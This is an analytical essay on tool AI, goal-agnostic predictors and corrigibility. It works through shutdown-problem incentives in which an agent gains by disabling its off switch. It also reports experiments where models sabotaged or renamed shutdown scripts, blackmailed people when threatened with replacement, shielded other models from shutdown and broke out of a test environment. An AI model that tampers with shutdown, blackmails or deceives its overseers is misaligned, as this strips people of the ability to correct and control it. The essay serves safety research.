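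Searching harder increases the remaining danger, because the plan that scores highest on an incomplete measure often exploits whatever the measure leaves out, and a stronger search is more likely to find that plan. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a tool that is asked to prevent human suffering and offers two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everybody young and immortal. Those labels make the choice easy, but real plans would be long, and a summary could omit the one consequence that people would have cared about.

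Armstrong describes another difficulty in *Tools want to become agents*. The best plan for an AI's owner makes good use of everything the owner controls, including the AI itself, which may be the owner's most powerful resource. An AI that plans honestly and has no wish to act may therefore recommend that its owner let it act.

### Internal search and bounded services

Bostrom defined a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". This definition depends on the designers' intentions, which he doubted would determine whether the system was goal-directed. In his terms, an oracle, which only answers questions, may be either an agent or a tool. A superintelligent tool would need powerful internal search and planning processes, and these might start to behave like an agent even though nobody had prepared for one. Bostrom thought an openly agent-like design could even be easier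 to predict, because its builders could keep its goals separate from its beliefs.

Grace questioned whether a powerful tool has to be a search process in the dangerous sense. A program that describes the main consequences of a user's own plan selects one description from a vast number of possible ones, but it selects for accuracy rather than for any effect on the world, much as an ideal goal-agnostic predictor does.

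Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services" in place of a single all-purpose planner. These services are many systems that each do a bounded task, including developing new services. Together they could reach superintelligent ability without a central agent. Agents would be one class of product among others rather than the main driver of progress. The bounds apply to a system's task and not to its knowledge, so a translation service could know a great deal about the world and still only translate.

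Like Grace, Drexler thought an advisory system can look for the best results of each possible action without trying to influence which action the client takes. He conceded that competition might still favour systems with perversely appealing messages, and that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build. Bounding a task does not make a system goal-agnostic either, since the congestion service has a bounded task and is not goal-agnostic. Bounding the task limits what the system is for and, with good engineering, how much damage a bad preference can do.

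### Why tools might turn into agents

Karnofsky had heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security against such people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that the pressure to build agents was much more general, because agents would be more intelligent than tools and would outcompete them economically.

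The economic half of the argument starts with the time people take to approve decisions. If human approval accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. As AI gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an AI takes 55 minutes to prepare a report and a person takes five minutes to approve it. Removing the person saves about 8% of the time. If a better AI prepares the report in five minutes, removing the person saves half the time.

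People working with an AI tool may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later players mainly picked among the computers' suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Branwen also pointed out that customers rarely want advice for its own sake, since someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination. He expected law and fear of disasters to slow the shift from tools to agents, but not to remove the pressure for it.

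The learning half is less obvious. Branwen argued that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions, and that it can do better wherever actions help it learn. Suppose a material fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a laboratory wants to find that temperature to within one degree. A system that chooses each test can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests, while one that has to learn from tests at random temperatures will need a thousand or more.

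Some skills hardly appear in passive data. A record of random robot-arm movements, for example, would contain almost no successful grips. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which took it to a professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen admitted that such methods are harder to build and can need far more computation, but he expected their advantage to grow as tasks get harder.

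Karnofsky partly answered this too. A tool can report which data would be useful and why, and a person can collect them. This would work for ten tests in a laboratory, but nobody could approve every move of every game that AlphaGo played against itself.

However, Branwen's notion of agency is very broad. His examples of useful actions include attention, which every transformer uses, including any that meet porby's definition of goal agnosticism. A system that selects its own training examples can also do so without preferring any state of the outside world. Much of the learning half of his argument could therefore be true without threatening goal agnosticism. The threat comes from learning by trial and error in the world, where a model is rewarded for steps that lead to later success.

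### porby's reply

porby accepts much of this. The *FAQ* grants that competition favours those who compete hardest, that a strong optimiser will achieve a given goal better than a weak one, and that a little more agency often helps. The reply is that an optimiser is only worth having if its user can specify the right goal. A strong optimiser in a complicated environment finds ways to score well that its user never thought to forbid. Such a system is dangerous, but it is also useless, and porby expects users to notice this in small failures long before a fatal one. They would do better with a predictor that can infer what they left unsaid.

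The other part of the reply concerns training. Suppose developers want a simulated two-legged figure to learn to run. If they give it 100 points for getting 100 metres from the start at any time, and nothing otherwise, it might flop along like a fish or exploit a simulator bug that launches it sideways at seven times the speed of sound. If they instead grade every movement for likeness to human motion, energy use and forward progress, it would probably run in a recognisably human way, and it would be much more likely to learn anything at all. Text prediction resembles the second method because training grades the model on every token. porby argues that this constraint leaves little room for stray goals and also helps make the model capable.

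In 2023, porby gave about a 70% chance that people could get strongly superhuman results from roughly goal-agnostic designs, and that the industry would tend towards them because they were more useful.

The reply is persuasive about optimisers with crude, hand-written goals, but weaker against agents that do roughly what their users want. It also depends on users seeing the failures. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model passed on applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries, and its measured accuracy went up, so a bank that looked only at the results would have thought the product had improved.

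### What has happened since

The economic half of Branwen's argument has held up well. Levine notes that the first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, but their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. One measure of this change is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Levine reports that the time horizon on a suite of software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. It doubled roughly every seven months, and faster towards the end.

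A time horizon measures the difficulty of the work an agent can do, not how long people leave it alone or how widely they use it. But people do give agents work on this scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists recent examples in which AI translated the 500,000-line codebase of the software project Bun into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Requiring a person to approve each step would have removed most of the benefit. The risks have also become concrete. Levine describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set out to hack the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a goal that came from another agent, not a human.

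The same list includes a success for AI used as a tool. An OpenAI system produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. A simple program can check the logic of such a proof, however strange the search that found it, and mathematicians need only confirm that it proves the right statement. Few plans for a company or a government can be checked this way.

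Branwen's claim about learning has a more mixed record. Large language models acquired most of their breadth by predicting fixed text, the passive kind of learning he expected to fall behind. He later remarked on how well GPT-3, which was trained only to predict, could imitate agents, and he counts imitation as a form of reinforcement learning. Developers then added trial and error, so training followed much the same order as AlphaGo's, with prediction first and practice afterwards. Levine calls reinforcement learning the dominant technique for training AI agents, and developers use it to improve models at mathematics and coding.

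porby was right that useful agents would not be maximisers of hand-written goals. Users give today's agents instructions in ordinary language, and the models fill in the gaps with what they learned from prediction. But the usefulness of predictors did not keep developers from training them on long tasks, where the reward may arrive only at the end, as it does for the simulated runner who gets 100 points or nothing. The argument from densely graded training now covers only part of how a leading model is made.

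*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, draws the stronger conclusion that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anybody wants a docile tool. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The episode shows initiative in pursuit of an assigned task, but not a preference that would persist under any other prompt, which a failure of goal agnosticism would require.

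### Tool AI as policy

Some people want governments to preserve AI's role as a tool, which the market is abandoning. *Engineering the future*, part of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, sorts AI systems by whether they have autonomy, generality and high capability. Systems with only one of these features are the least troubling. Systems with two, such as a capable and general question-answerer that takes no action, are more useful but riskier, and would need careful management. Aguirre would prohibit systems that fully combine all three and back the ban with limits on computing power.

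Within those limits, people would make the important decisions. Where a system did act alone, its developers would have to state the probability of a failure and justify it, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Aguirre thinks humanity would lose surprisingly little, because scientists with powerful tools could do most of what people hope for from autonomous AI, though he accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer. He also says that a tool is not inherently safe, and compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

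By September 2026, according to Levine, legislators had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK House of Commons and announced another in the US Congress. Such a ban restricts AI systems by capability rather than role, so it could cover a superhuman oracle that never acts and still allow a modestly capable autonomous agent.

One objection to favouring tools is that whoever next built an agent could use all the abilities the tools had gained. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that it might even be better to speed up research on agents and slow down research on tools that plan, so that agents arrive while the available planning ability is still small. That advice is much less persuasive now, because developers have kept turning language models into agents and little unused ability has built up. The objection applies better to a strict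 ban on agents. Every improvement in permitted tools would increase what somebody could gain by breaking the ban, and breaking it might take only a short program that runs the tool's suggestions.

Regulators who inspected only the model would miss that program. To enforce a rule about tools, they would have to inspect the deployed system, including which commands it can run, which accounts it can use and whether a person has time to refuse. To learn whether the model has goals of its own, they would need other evidence, such as how developers trained it and how it behaves across many unrelated prompts.

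## Does goal agnosticism make a system corrigible?

Goal agnosticism gives a system no reason to resist correction or to help with it. Corrigibility in its fuller sense includes helping as well as not resisting. A system can also be corrigible without being goal-agnostic. For example, it might accept correction because it wants people to stay in control, which is a preference about the world.

### Why an ordinary agent protects itself from shutdown

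Suppose an agent values a finished task at 100 and cares about nothing else. It sees a 30% chance that its operators will shut it down before it finishes. It can prevent this by disabling the off switch, which would reduce the value it gets by 5. Its expected value is 0.7 × 100 = 70 if it leaves the switch alone and 100 − 5 = 95 if it disables it, so it disables the switch. With the same reduction of 5, it would do so whenever the chance of shutdown was above 5%.

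The agent doesn't need any wish to survive. If the operators planned to shut it down after the task, it would leave the off switch alone. Making the agent myopic would help only if the task would be completed beyond its time horizon.

The programmers might try subtracting 20 points for tampering, but disabling the switch would then be worth 75, which is still more than 70. A penalty of 30 would work here, but it would fail if the task were worth 1,000. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raises the deeper objection that penalties give an agent a reason to search for forms of tampering or deception that the penalty doesn't cover. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

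Another idea is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. If this reward is r, leaving the switch alone is worth 70 + 0.3r, which beats disabling it once r is above about 83. But if the agent can also press the button itself, at a penalty of 5, it will do so once r is above about 107. The reward therefore has to fall between about 83 and 107, and this range shrinks towards 100 as the penalty for tampering gets smaller. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both failures, and warn that if the reward is too large, an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do harm to make people press it.

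Even a well-chosen reward can become wrong later. Suppose r is 100 and the agent learns that its finished task will be worth only 60. Waiting is now worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72, while pressing the button is worth 95.

Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" addresses this by continually adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues found that their version of this method gives the agent an incentive to have the button pressed when the outcome is bad. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10. The adjustment then raises the pressed case to 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 instead of 5 and builds the arm.

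The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved three theorems about the problem in *The shutdown problem* (2024). Thornley takes them to suggest that even agents that satisfy harmless-looking assumptions will often interfere with the button, either by blocking it or by getting someone to press it, and will do so even when they have to give something up.

### Five requirements and an ideal predictor

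Soares and colleagues set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby checks an ideal predictor against each of them, with these results:

| Requirement | Does an ideal predictor meet it? |
|---|---|
| It shuts down when someone presses the button | Only with the help of the surrounding software |
| It has no incentive to prevent the press | Yes |
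| It has no incentive to cause the press | Yes |
| It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | No |
| Otherwise, it maximises the programmers' utility function | No |

The predictor has no reason to interfere with the shutdown switch because its utility function covers only its next output. Its utility doesn't fall if the operators shut it down before a task is finished. Any attempt to interfere would also have to show up as a bias in its predictions, and we assume the ideal predictor has no such bias.

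The predictor has no incentive to shut down either, so porby leaves shutdown to the software that runs it, which can be an ordinary program that stops calling the model. Stopping could still be dangerous if the predictor had been directing heavy machinery, in which case people would need its help to plan a safe shutdown. Soares and colleagues raise the same difficulty for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all its machines at once may endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built first requires part of the agent to keep running for hours or days.

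The requirement about other agents is harder to meet from outside. An ideal predictor neither favours nor avoids successors that resist shutdown. The *FAQ* gives the example of a user who asks for a really good recipe and receives a script that launches a powerful new agent. porby treats this as a failure to specify the request, and thinks a capable model could infer that nobody asking for a recipe wants such a script. But people have to condition the model in a way that produces this inference, because the predictor itself has no preference against launching the agent.

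porby also applies the idea of a successor to ordinary text generation, where the character at one step is in a sense the successor of the character at the step before. Small changes can add up until a professional question-and-answer service turns into an obsessive stalker. The model is the same throughout, but the later character may be much less willing to accept correction. porby suggests training the model to respond to a special token by checking the recent text for errors and danger, and having other goal-agnostic models monitor the output.

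All of this applies to the model, not its simulacra. If a predictor continues the log of an agent that values its task at 100, an accurate continuation may include the command that disables the switch. If the deployed system then runs that command, the switch stops working, even though the predictor has no preference about the result. The *FAQ* accepts that people could make a goal-agnostic system behave incorrigibly, but says this would take a series of bad decisions.

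### Is it an advantage not to pursue the programmers' goal?

porby suspects that failing the last requirement is a feature, as long as the system still does what the requirement was meant to achieve. The utility function in question is only the programmers' first attempt to state what they want, and Soares and colleagues themselves describe it as potentially flawed. A strong maximiser is likely to find and exploit the flaws, whereas an ideal predictor does not pursue the function at all.

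Soares and colleagues found that the last two requirements conflict, which gives porby's view some support. They imagine an agent writing software to control the machines on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey a stop signal lowers utility by 1 point under the programmers' function, and that leaving this feature out lowers it by 1,000 points under the function meant to govern shutdown. An agent with utility indifference leaves the feature out, because the adjustment offsets the 1,000-point loss. The agent has to do this to act exactly like a maximiser of the programmers' function until someone presses the button.

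Requiring an agent to preserve the stop signal no matter what would not work either, since it could then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues concluded that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation entirely. Giving up the last requirement, as porby does, removes the conflict.

However, the last requirement is also what makes the agent useful. A rock has no incentive to cause or prevent a button press, but, as porby says, it can't help with hard problems. People have to condition a predictor to get useful work out of it, and that work may require a simulacrum that pursues a goal over many steps. The conflict between finishing the task and allowing shutdown can then return in the simulacrum.

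porby's claim is therefore right about the model but only partly right about the deployed system. People can choose how hard the simulacrum pursues its goal, and if they choose badly, the model has no reason to stop them from trying again. Simple safeguards also have a better chance of working. The *FAQ* suggests having several independent monitors check the output and stopping the system if any of them raises an alarm. That is more promising when the model isn't looking for ways past the monitors, though a sufficiently capable and hostile simulacrum might still do so.

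### Accepting correction and helping with it

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists" many forms of correction. Some of their requirements go beyond tolerance, since a corrigible agent should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least tell its programmers about them.

Suppose a wire behind the off switch comes loose overnight. The agent that values its task at 100 benefits from leaving it loose. An ideal predictor does not benefit, but it would mention the wire only if a warning were a likely continuation of its input. An agent that wanted people to be able to stop it would tell them about the wire without being asked.

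The online reference work Arbital makes a similar distinction in *Utility indifference*, which describes a design in which an AI wants to preserve its switch but does not want either to prevent people from using it or to cause them to use it. A goal-agnostic system has neither of these unwanted incentives, but goal agnosticism does not give it the wish to preserve the switch.

People can still get help from a goal-agnostic model by asking for it. If they have it continue a careful engineer's maintenance log, the engineer may well report the loose wire. porby hopes that broad instructions like this could produce an intuitively corrigible system, even if nobody can define corrigibility mathematically. But the help would depend on the prompt, and a different one could produce a saboteur who cuts the wire.

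Goal agnosticism is also connected to corrigibility partly by definition, because the rarity clause requires that a system almost never act by default as an optimiser with "incorrigible" preferences. Since this is already part of showing that a system is goal-agnostic, it can't be counted as a further benefit. The preference clause does more to explain why the model would accept correction, because a model with no goal in the world has none that correction could interfere with.

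The word "incorrigible" also means that a powerful optimiser with corrigible preferences could satisfy the rarity clause, although it would still have to satisfy the preference clause.

### An agent that wants people to stay in control

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed such an optimiser in *CAST* ("corrigibility as singular target", 2024). Harms would train an agent whose only basic goal is to be corrigible to its "principal", the person or group in charge of it. The agent would look for flaws in itself, report them, and help its principal fix them. If asked for a cup of coffee, it would check that the cup wouldn't burn anyone and then bring it.

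If this worked, the agent would be corrigible but not goal-agnostic. No matter what anyone typed into it, it would want its principal to be able to correct it, which is an unconditional preference about the world. An agent with such a preference isn't goal-agnostic, even if people like the preference. In a discussion below the *FAQ*, porby says that a system that refuses to experiment on humans even when prompted to also departs from goal agnosticism.

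Harms makes corrigibility the only goal because any other goal could compete with it. Wiblin explains that earlier researchers hoped to build agents that would pursue a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and also be corrigible. But an agent that values a cure has the same reason to protect itself as the agent that values its task at 100. In Harms's scheme, the agent would work on a cure because its principal asked it to, and would stop if the principal changed their mind.

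Most goals also lead an agent to protect the goal itself. Harms imagines an agent that is 60% devoted to making paperclips and 40% to making staples. It would resist changes to this mixture, since a shift either way would lead to less of something it wants. An agent that wanted only to switch itself off would be harmless but useless. Harms considers corrigibility nearly unique in being useful without giving an agent a reason to protect its current goals.

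Developers might therefore be able to fix an agent that is only nearly corrigible. For example, an agent might defer to experienced engineers but not to trainees. If the experienced engineers noticed this flaw, the agent would let them correct it and might even help. Harms originally compared this process to a ball rolling into a basin, with full corrigibility at the bottom, but warned that an agent might also become less corrigible over time.

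In November 2025, Harms published serious criticisms of the proposal, including its basin metaphor. Harms argued that a mind that behaves almost corrigibly might need an entirely different design, rather than a small adjustment, to become fully corrigible. Harms also expected signs of flaws to disappear early in testing while the flaws themselves remained. An engineer who has silenced a worrying engine noise can run the engine to check whether the fault is gone, but deploying a powerful AI to check for flaws could be catastrophic.

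The mathematical version failed more dramatically. Harms measured a person's power as the average outcome when the person acts on a given set of values, judged by those values, minus the average outcome when the person acts on some other set. The agent was supposed to increase this difference by making people's actions more effective, but it could also do so by making the subtracted outcomes terrible.

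Suppose obedience gives a first average of 1 and a second average of 0, so the measured power is 1. If the agent can lower the second average to −100 without changing the first, the measured power rises to 101. Harms found that an agent could do this by ruining the world whenever a person's action matched their real values and obeying whenever it didn't. People usually act on their real values, so the agent would usually ruin the world.

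This defeats the formula, but not the general idea of an agent that wants to be correctable. It also shows the risk of giving a powerful optimiser any goal about the world, even one meant to keep people in control. Even if such an agent worked, its principal could still misuse it, as Harms emphasises.

Both approaches could start with a predictive model. Harms describes training the model on examples of corrigible behaviour, then searching at length for situations in which it behaves differently. porby would condition the model to be helpful. Harms wants corrigibility to hold under every condition, whereas in a goal-agnostic system it would remain one condition among many.

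### Agents built from predictions

People can turn a predictor into an agent by asking it what a successful agent would do next and then carrying out the answer. In *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, Raymond D (2024) argues that such agents can perform well without learning to resist some kinds of shutdown.

In the argument's hypothetical example, a player tries to get a high score in an Atari game. A supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing a button that ends the game and cuts the score to zero, but the player can disconnect the button at any time. Standard reinforcement learning would eventually teach the player to disconnect it as soon as possible.

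A decision transformer learns differently. Its developers train it to predict records of past games, each labelled with the final score, and then give it a high score as a condition. It chooses its actions by predicting what a player with that score would have done. By Bayes' rule,

P(disconnect | high score) ∝ P(high score | disconnect) × P(disconnect).

If players in the training data rarely disconnected the button, the last factor is small, and the agent will rarely disconnect it either.

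Suppose 1% of past players disconnected the button, and half of all players got a high score unless the supervisor stopped them. The chance of a high score was then 0.5 for those who disconnected the button and 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 for those who didn't. Among the high scorers, the share who had disconnected it is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.495) ≈ 1.01%.

Asking for a high score barely changes the chance of tampering. A maximiser would always disconnect the button if doing so carried no penalty, because 0.5 is more than 0.495.

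The protection weakens when shutdown is likely. If the supervisor presses the button in 90% of the games where it still works, about 9% of high scorers will have disconnected it. If the supervisor presses it in 99.9% of those games, about 91% will have, so an accurate prediction of how a high scorer plays will usually include tampering.

Raymond D expects the example to break if the supervisor has to take two actions in a row to shut the player down. This is probably because the first action warns the player. After it, the risk of shutdown rises above 1%, and most players who still get a high score may be those who disconnected the button in time.

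The result also depends entirely on the training data. If most players in the records disconnected the button, the agent would learn to disconnect it too. For a language model, the records include what people have written about machines and people who are about to be stopped.

This argument adds to porby's claim about the model because it concerns the agent that people build from the predictor. Even a simulacrum with a goal may leave the switch alone if the agents it imitates usually did. But this tendency to behave normally would not lead the agent to repair a broken button unless normal players repaired it.

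### Shutdown experiments on deployed models

Researchers have tested how language model agents respond to shutdown, but mostly with models that had further training, including reinforcement learning, after learning to predict text. The results are therefore evidence about trained agents, not ideal predictors.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when its instructions told it to allow a shutdown.

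In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a modified version to find out why, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, it received a message that the next request would shut it down, which would prevent it from submitting anything.

The team counted the model as compliant only if it immediately made the next request. The results were:

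| Instructions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The 7% comes from the strict measure, so the other 93% of runs include harmless delays, such as the model saving its work or submitting its answers early, as well as sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. More worryingly, the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it, even after the advance warning.

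OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, tested in 500 runs each with the clearer instructions, also complied every time. All three models complied in every run when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The team concluded that the models were trying to finish their task and were unsure which instruction took priority. This fits the agent that values its task at 100, which resists shutdown only while the task is unfinished. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned completing the task or saving its progress, which supports this explanation. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so Gemini may not have treated the shutdown as real.

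Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. In Google DeepMind's environment, Palisade's wording was less effective than Google DeepMind's. Both groups still thought the models were mainly trying to complete the task, not to survive. They differed more on how far clear instructions could solve the problem.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's report argued that the task explanation was not reassuring. Resisting shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so the theory of instrumental behaviour never required a separate wish to survive. In the commenter's view, the models had followed the reasoning that safety researchers feared, and the clearer instructions had outweighed it. The commenter added that developers could not list every harmful shortcut in a prompt, and that longer reinforcement learning might strengthen such reasoning.

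One of the researchers replied that protecting the current task is different from having learned to protect oneself in general. The experiment fitted the first explanation and gave little additional evidence for the second. The commenter thought the distinction mattered little, since a model that reasons this way about one task could do the same for many others.

Both sides have a point, but for goal agnosticism it matters whether the preference was conditional. The preference for finishing these maths problems was conditional because it came from the prompt, whereas a general preference for staying switched on would be unconditional. The experiment found no sign of a general preference, although it could easily have missed a weak one. It also showed that a conditional goal is enough to make a deployed system tamper with its shutdown mechanism.

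In other experiments, run by Anthropic, models sometimes resorted to blackmail when the only pressure on them was the threat of replacement, which is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. Explicit instructions not to cause harm did not reliably prevent the blackmail.

Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models protected other models from shutdown, the kind of behaviour Bengio had pointed to. They did this more often when they knew that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggested that, besides imitating people, the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

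If a model kept that aversion under every prompt, it would fail the preference clause, even if the motive were kind. If only the assistant character had the aversion, the model could still be goal-agnostic. To find out which is true, researchers would have to look for the same bias when the model writes as other characters, as Marks and colleagues did with their coin flip.

A shutdown test of a base model would need a different standard from the one Google DeepMind used. If the prompt described a character who badly wanted to finish a task, some accurate continuations would have the character tamper with the switch. Researchers would have to check whether the model wrote about tampering more often than the prompt warranted, and whether it still did so when the character had nothing to gain from staying on.

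## How do myopia, non-agency, tool status and corrigibility bear on one another?

Having one of these properties rarely guarantees having another. The few exceptions require a strict reading of "myopic" or a lenient reading of "corrigible". In the table, "non-agentic" means what safety researchers mean by it, not what decision theorists mean.

| If a system is | must it be myopic? | must it be non-agentic? | must it be a tool? | must it be corrigible? |
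|---|---|---|---|---|
| myopic | – | Only if it is consequence-blind | No | No |
| non-agentic | Only in the sense of being consequence-blind | – | No | Only in the sense of having no reason to resist |
| a tool | No | No | – | No |
| corrigible | Only under a very strict definition | No | No | – |

Tool status is only a role, so it implies nothing about whether a system is myopic, an agent or corrigible. A pension fund's planning tool that looks 60 years ahead is not myopic. The traffic service that hides fast routes is used as a tool but is an agent. It also has a reason to keep its developers from noticing what it does, because the congestion would return if they corrected it.

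Myopia, non-agency and corrigibility don't make a system a tool. A trading program that values only the profit on its next trade is myopic, but it trades without asking anyone. A fraud predictor may have no aims, yet a bank's software can freeze every account that scores above 0.9 before a person reviews it. A warehouse robot that always stops on request may still work all night unsupervised.

### Myopia and agency

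A value-myopic system can still be an agent, like the one that maximises a shop's sales until midnight. But a consequence-blind system cannot be an agent, because it ignores the effects of its outputs and so cannot choose outputs for those effects.

In the other direction, a non-agentic system doesn't have to be cognitively myopic or value-myopic, as ordinary text predictors show.

### Why myopia is not enough for corrigibility

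Value myopia doesn't guarantee corrigibility. A system that cares only about what happens before midnight still resists being switched off at 11 p.m. Even a system that cared only about the next second could do great harm in the first half of that second if this made the rest of it better by its own values.

Consequence-blindness removes the incentive to resist, but a network could still copy resistance as a habit from the people in its training data.

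Rubi Hudson points out in *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* (2025) that an agent whose goal covers only the outside world one step ahead is indifferent to being shut down after that step, but will perform poorly. Developers can recover the performance by immediately rewarding each action with the predicted total value of everything it will lead to. But that prediction depends on whether the agent will still be running. If disabling the off switch raises the predicted total from 70 to 95, a myopic agent whose goal is a high prediction will disable it.

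Christiano and Hudson both keep the agent's horizon short but change what it seeks within that horizon. Christiano bases the goal on the overseer's judgement, while Hudson bases it on a prediction that leaves out shutdown.

### Christiano's argument from approval

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for using approval to guide an agent's actions in a 2017 post also titled *Corrigibility*. He uses the word broadly to describe a system that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He considers an "act-based" agent, which follows its overseer's short-term preferences. In the approval-directed version, the agent takes whichever action it predicts the overseer would be happiest with.

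Overseers have preferences about the agent as well as its task. They want it to turn off when they press the button and not to lie to them. An agent that predicts these preferences well will turn off because its overseers would prefer that, so nobody has to balance a reward for shutdown against the value of the task. If overseers wish the agent were more corrigible, it has predicted their preferences wrongly.

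An agent's incentive to deceive its overseer can depend on when the overseer judges the action. Suppose an accounting agent has lost a client's records and can either report the loss or forge replacements. If it seeks the rating that the overseer will give next week, forgery might earn 9 out of 10, because the overseer won't know about it, while a report earns 4. If it seeks the rating that the overseer would give the plan now, knowing that it involves forgery, forgery earns 0 and the report still earns 4. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, credits this framing to the researcher Abram Demski. A plan to brainwash the overseer also scores badly this way, because the overseer rating it has not yet been brainwashed.

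Such an agent is myopic only in a limited sense. *Act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains that the relevant preferences are what people would want to happen in the near term if they had a long time to think about it. In its example, the chess move that AlphaZero's network suggests without searching is AlphaZero's short-term preference, and the move it chooses after a long search is its short-term preference on reflection. The agent may therefore seek approval only for its next action, even though that approval takes account of distant consequences, as in MONA. Its corrigibility comes from the content of the approval, not from the short horizon.

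Christiano also argues that the agent needs only a rough understanding of its overseer. It can easily predict that people object to being misled, and judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a good deception. If an agent accepts correction only because doing so serves its own long-term values, its cooperation is more fragile, since a small difference between its values and the overseer's could make them adversaries.

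Christiano concludes from this that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction". An agent that is slightly wrong about its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better. So when it builds a successor, it tries to give it the overseer's actual preferences instead of its own distorted version. Christiano compares this to walking along the floor of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because the walker drifts back to the middle after a misstep.

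### Objections to the argument

Byrnes raises two problems. The first is that people cannot inspect the billions or trillions of plans that a capable system would consider, so developers would have to train a stand-in for the overseer, which will sometimes be wrong. An agent that searches for the most approved plan will tend to find those errors. The second is that the stand-in is limited to the overseer's knowledge. If the agent is inventing a new technology, many of its ideas will involve concepts that the overseer has never encountered and cannot judge.

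Byrnes still thinks the idea may be worth saving, because people sometimes seem to work this way. Someone who admires an honest mentor usually won't trick the mentor into thinking them honest, because they imagine the mentor disapproving as soon as they think of the trick. This suggests the motivation is compatible with general intelligence, but Byrnes has no plan for building it into a machine.

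The claim that a rough picture is enough works best for off switches. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, beyond a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires working out human values first. When an adviser explains three pension plans, for example, the order and emphasis will affect the client's choice, and it is hard to say which influences are manipulative without some view of what the client cares about. An overseer can also be mistaken about control itself, for instance after an AI has talked them into a new opinion.

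Christiano concedes that any learned form of corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations, and he would rely on adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave. He reports Yudkowsky's worry that an AI could seem corrigible while it is weaker than people, then apply the same principle in extreme ways once it can reason further. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule it could reconsider. Whether he is right depends on how a future network represents what it has learned, which neither of them could observe.

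Others besides Harms have criticized the idea of a corrigibility basin. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) treats it as an abstract description of how engineers test a design, understand its problems and fix them. An agent that doesn't interfere makes this work possible, but the engineers still have to find and understand each flaw, and the agent's good will doesn't ensure that they can.

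### Hubinger's route through indifference

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, looked for a form of corrigibility that people could verify by inspecting a model's internals, because verifying it from behaviour alone would mean testing every possible input.

One candidate is indifference, in which a model represents some part of the world but doesn't try to influence it. A mapmaker, for example, redraws the map when a river moves but doesn't dig a new channel to match the map. Hubinger suggests that this one-way adjustment is natural for any agent that cares about the world rather than its own picture of it, so training might find such agents fairly easily. An agent could likewise know about its off switch without trying to control its use.

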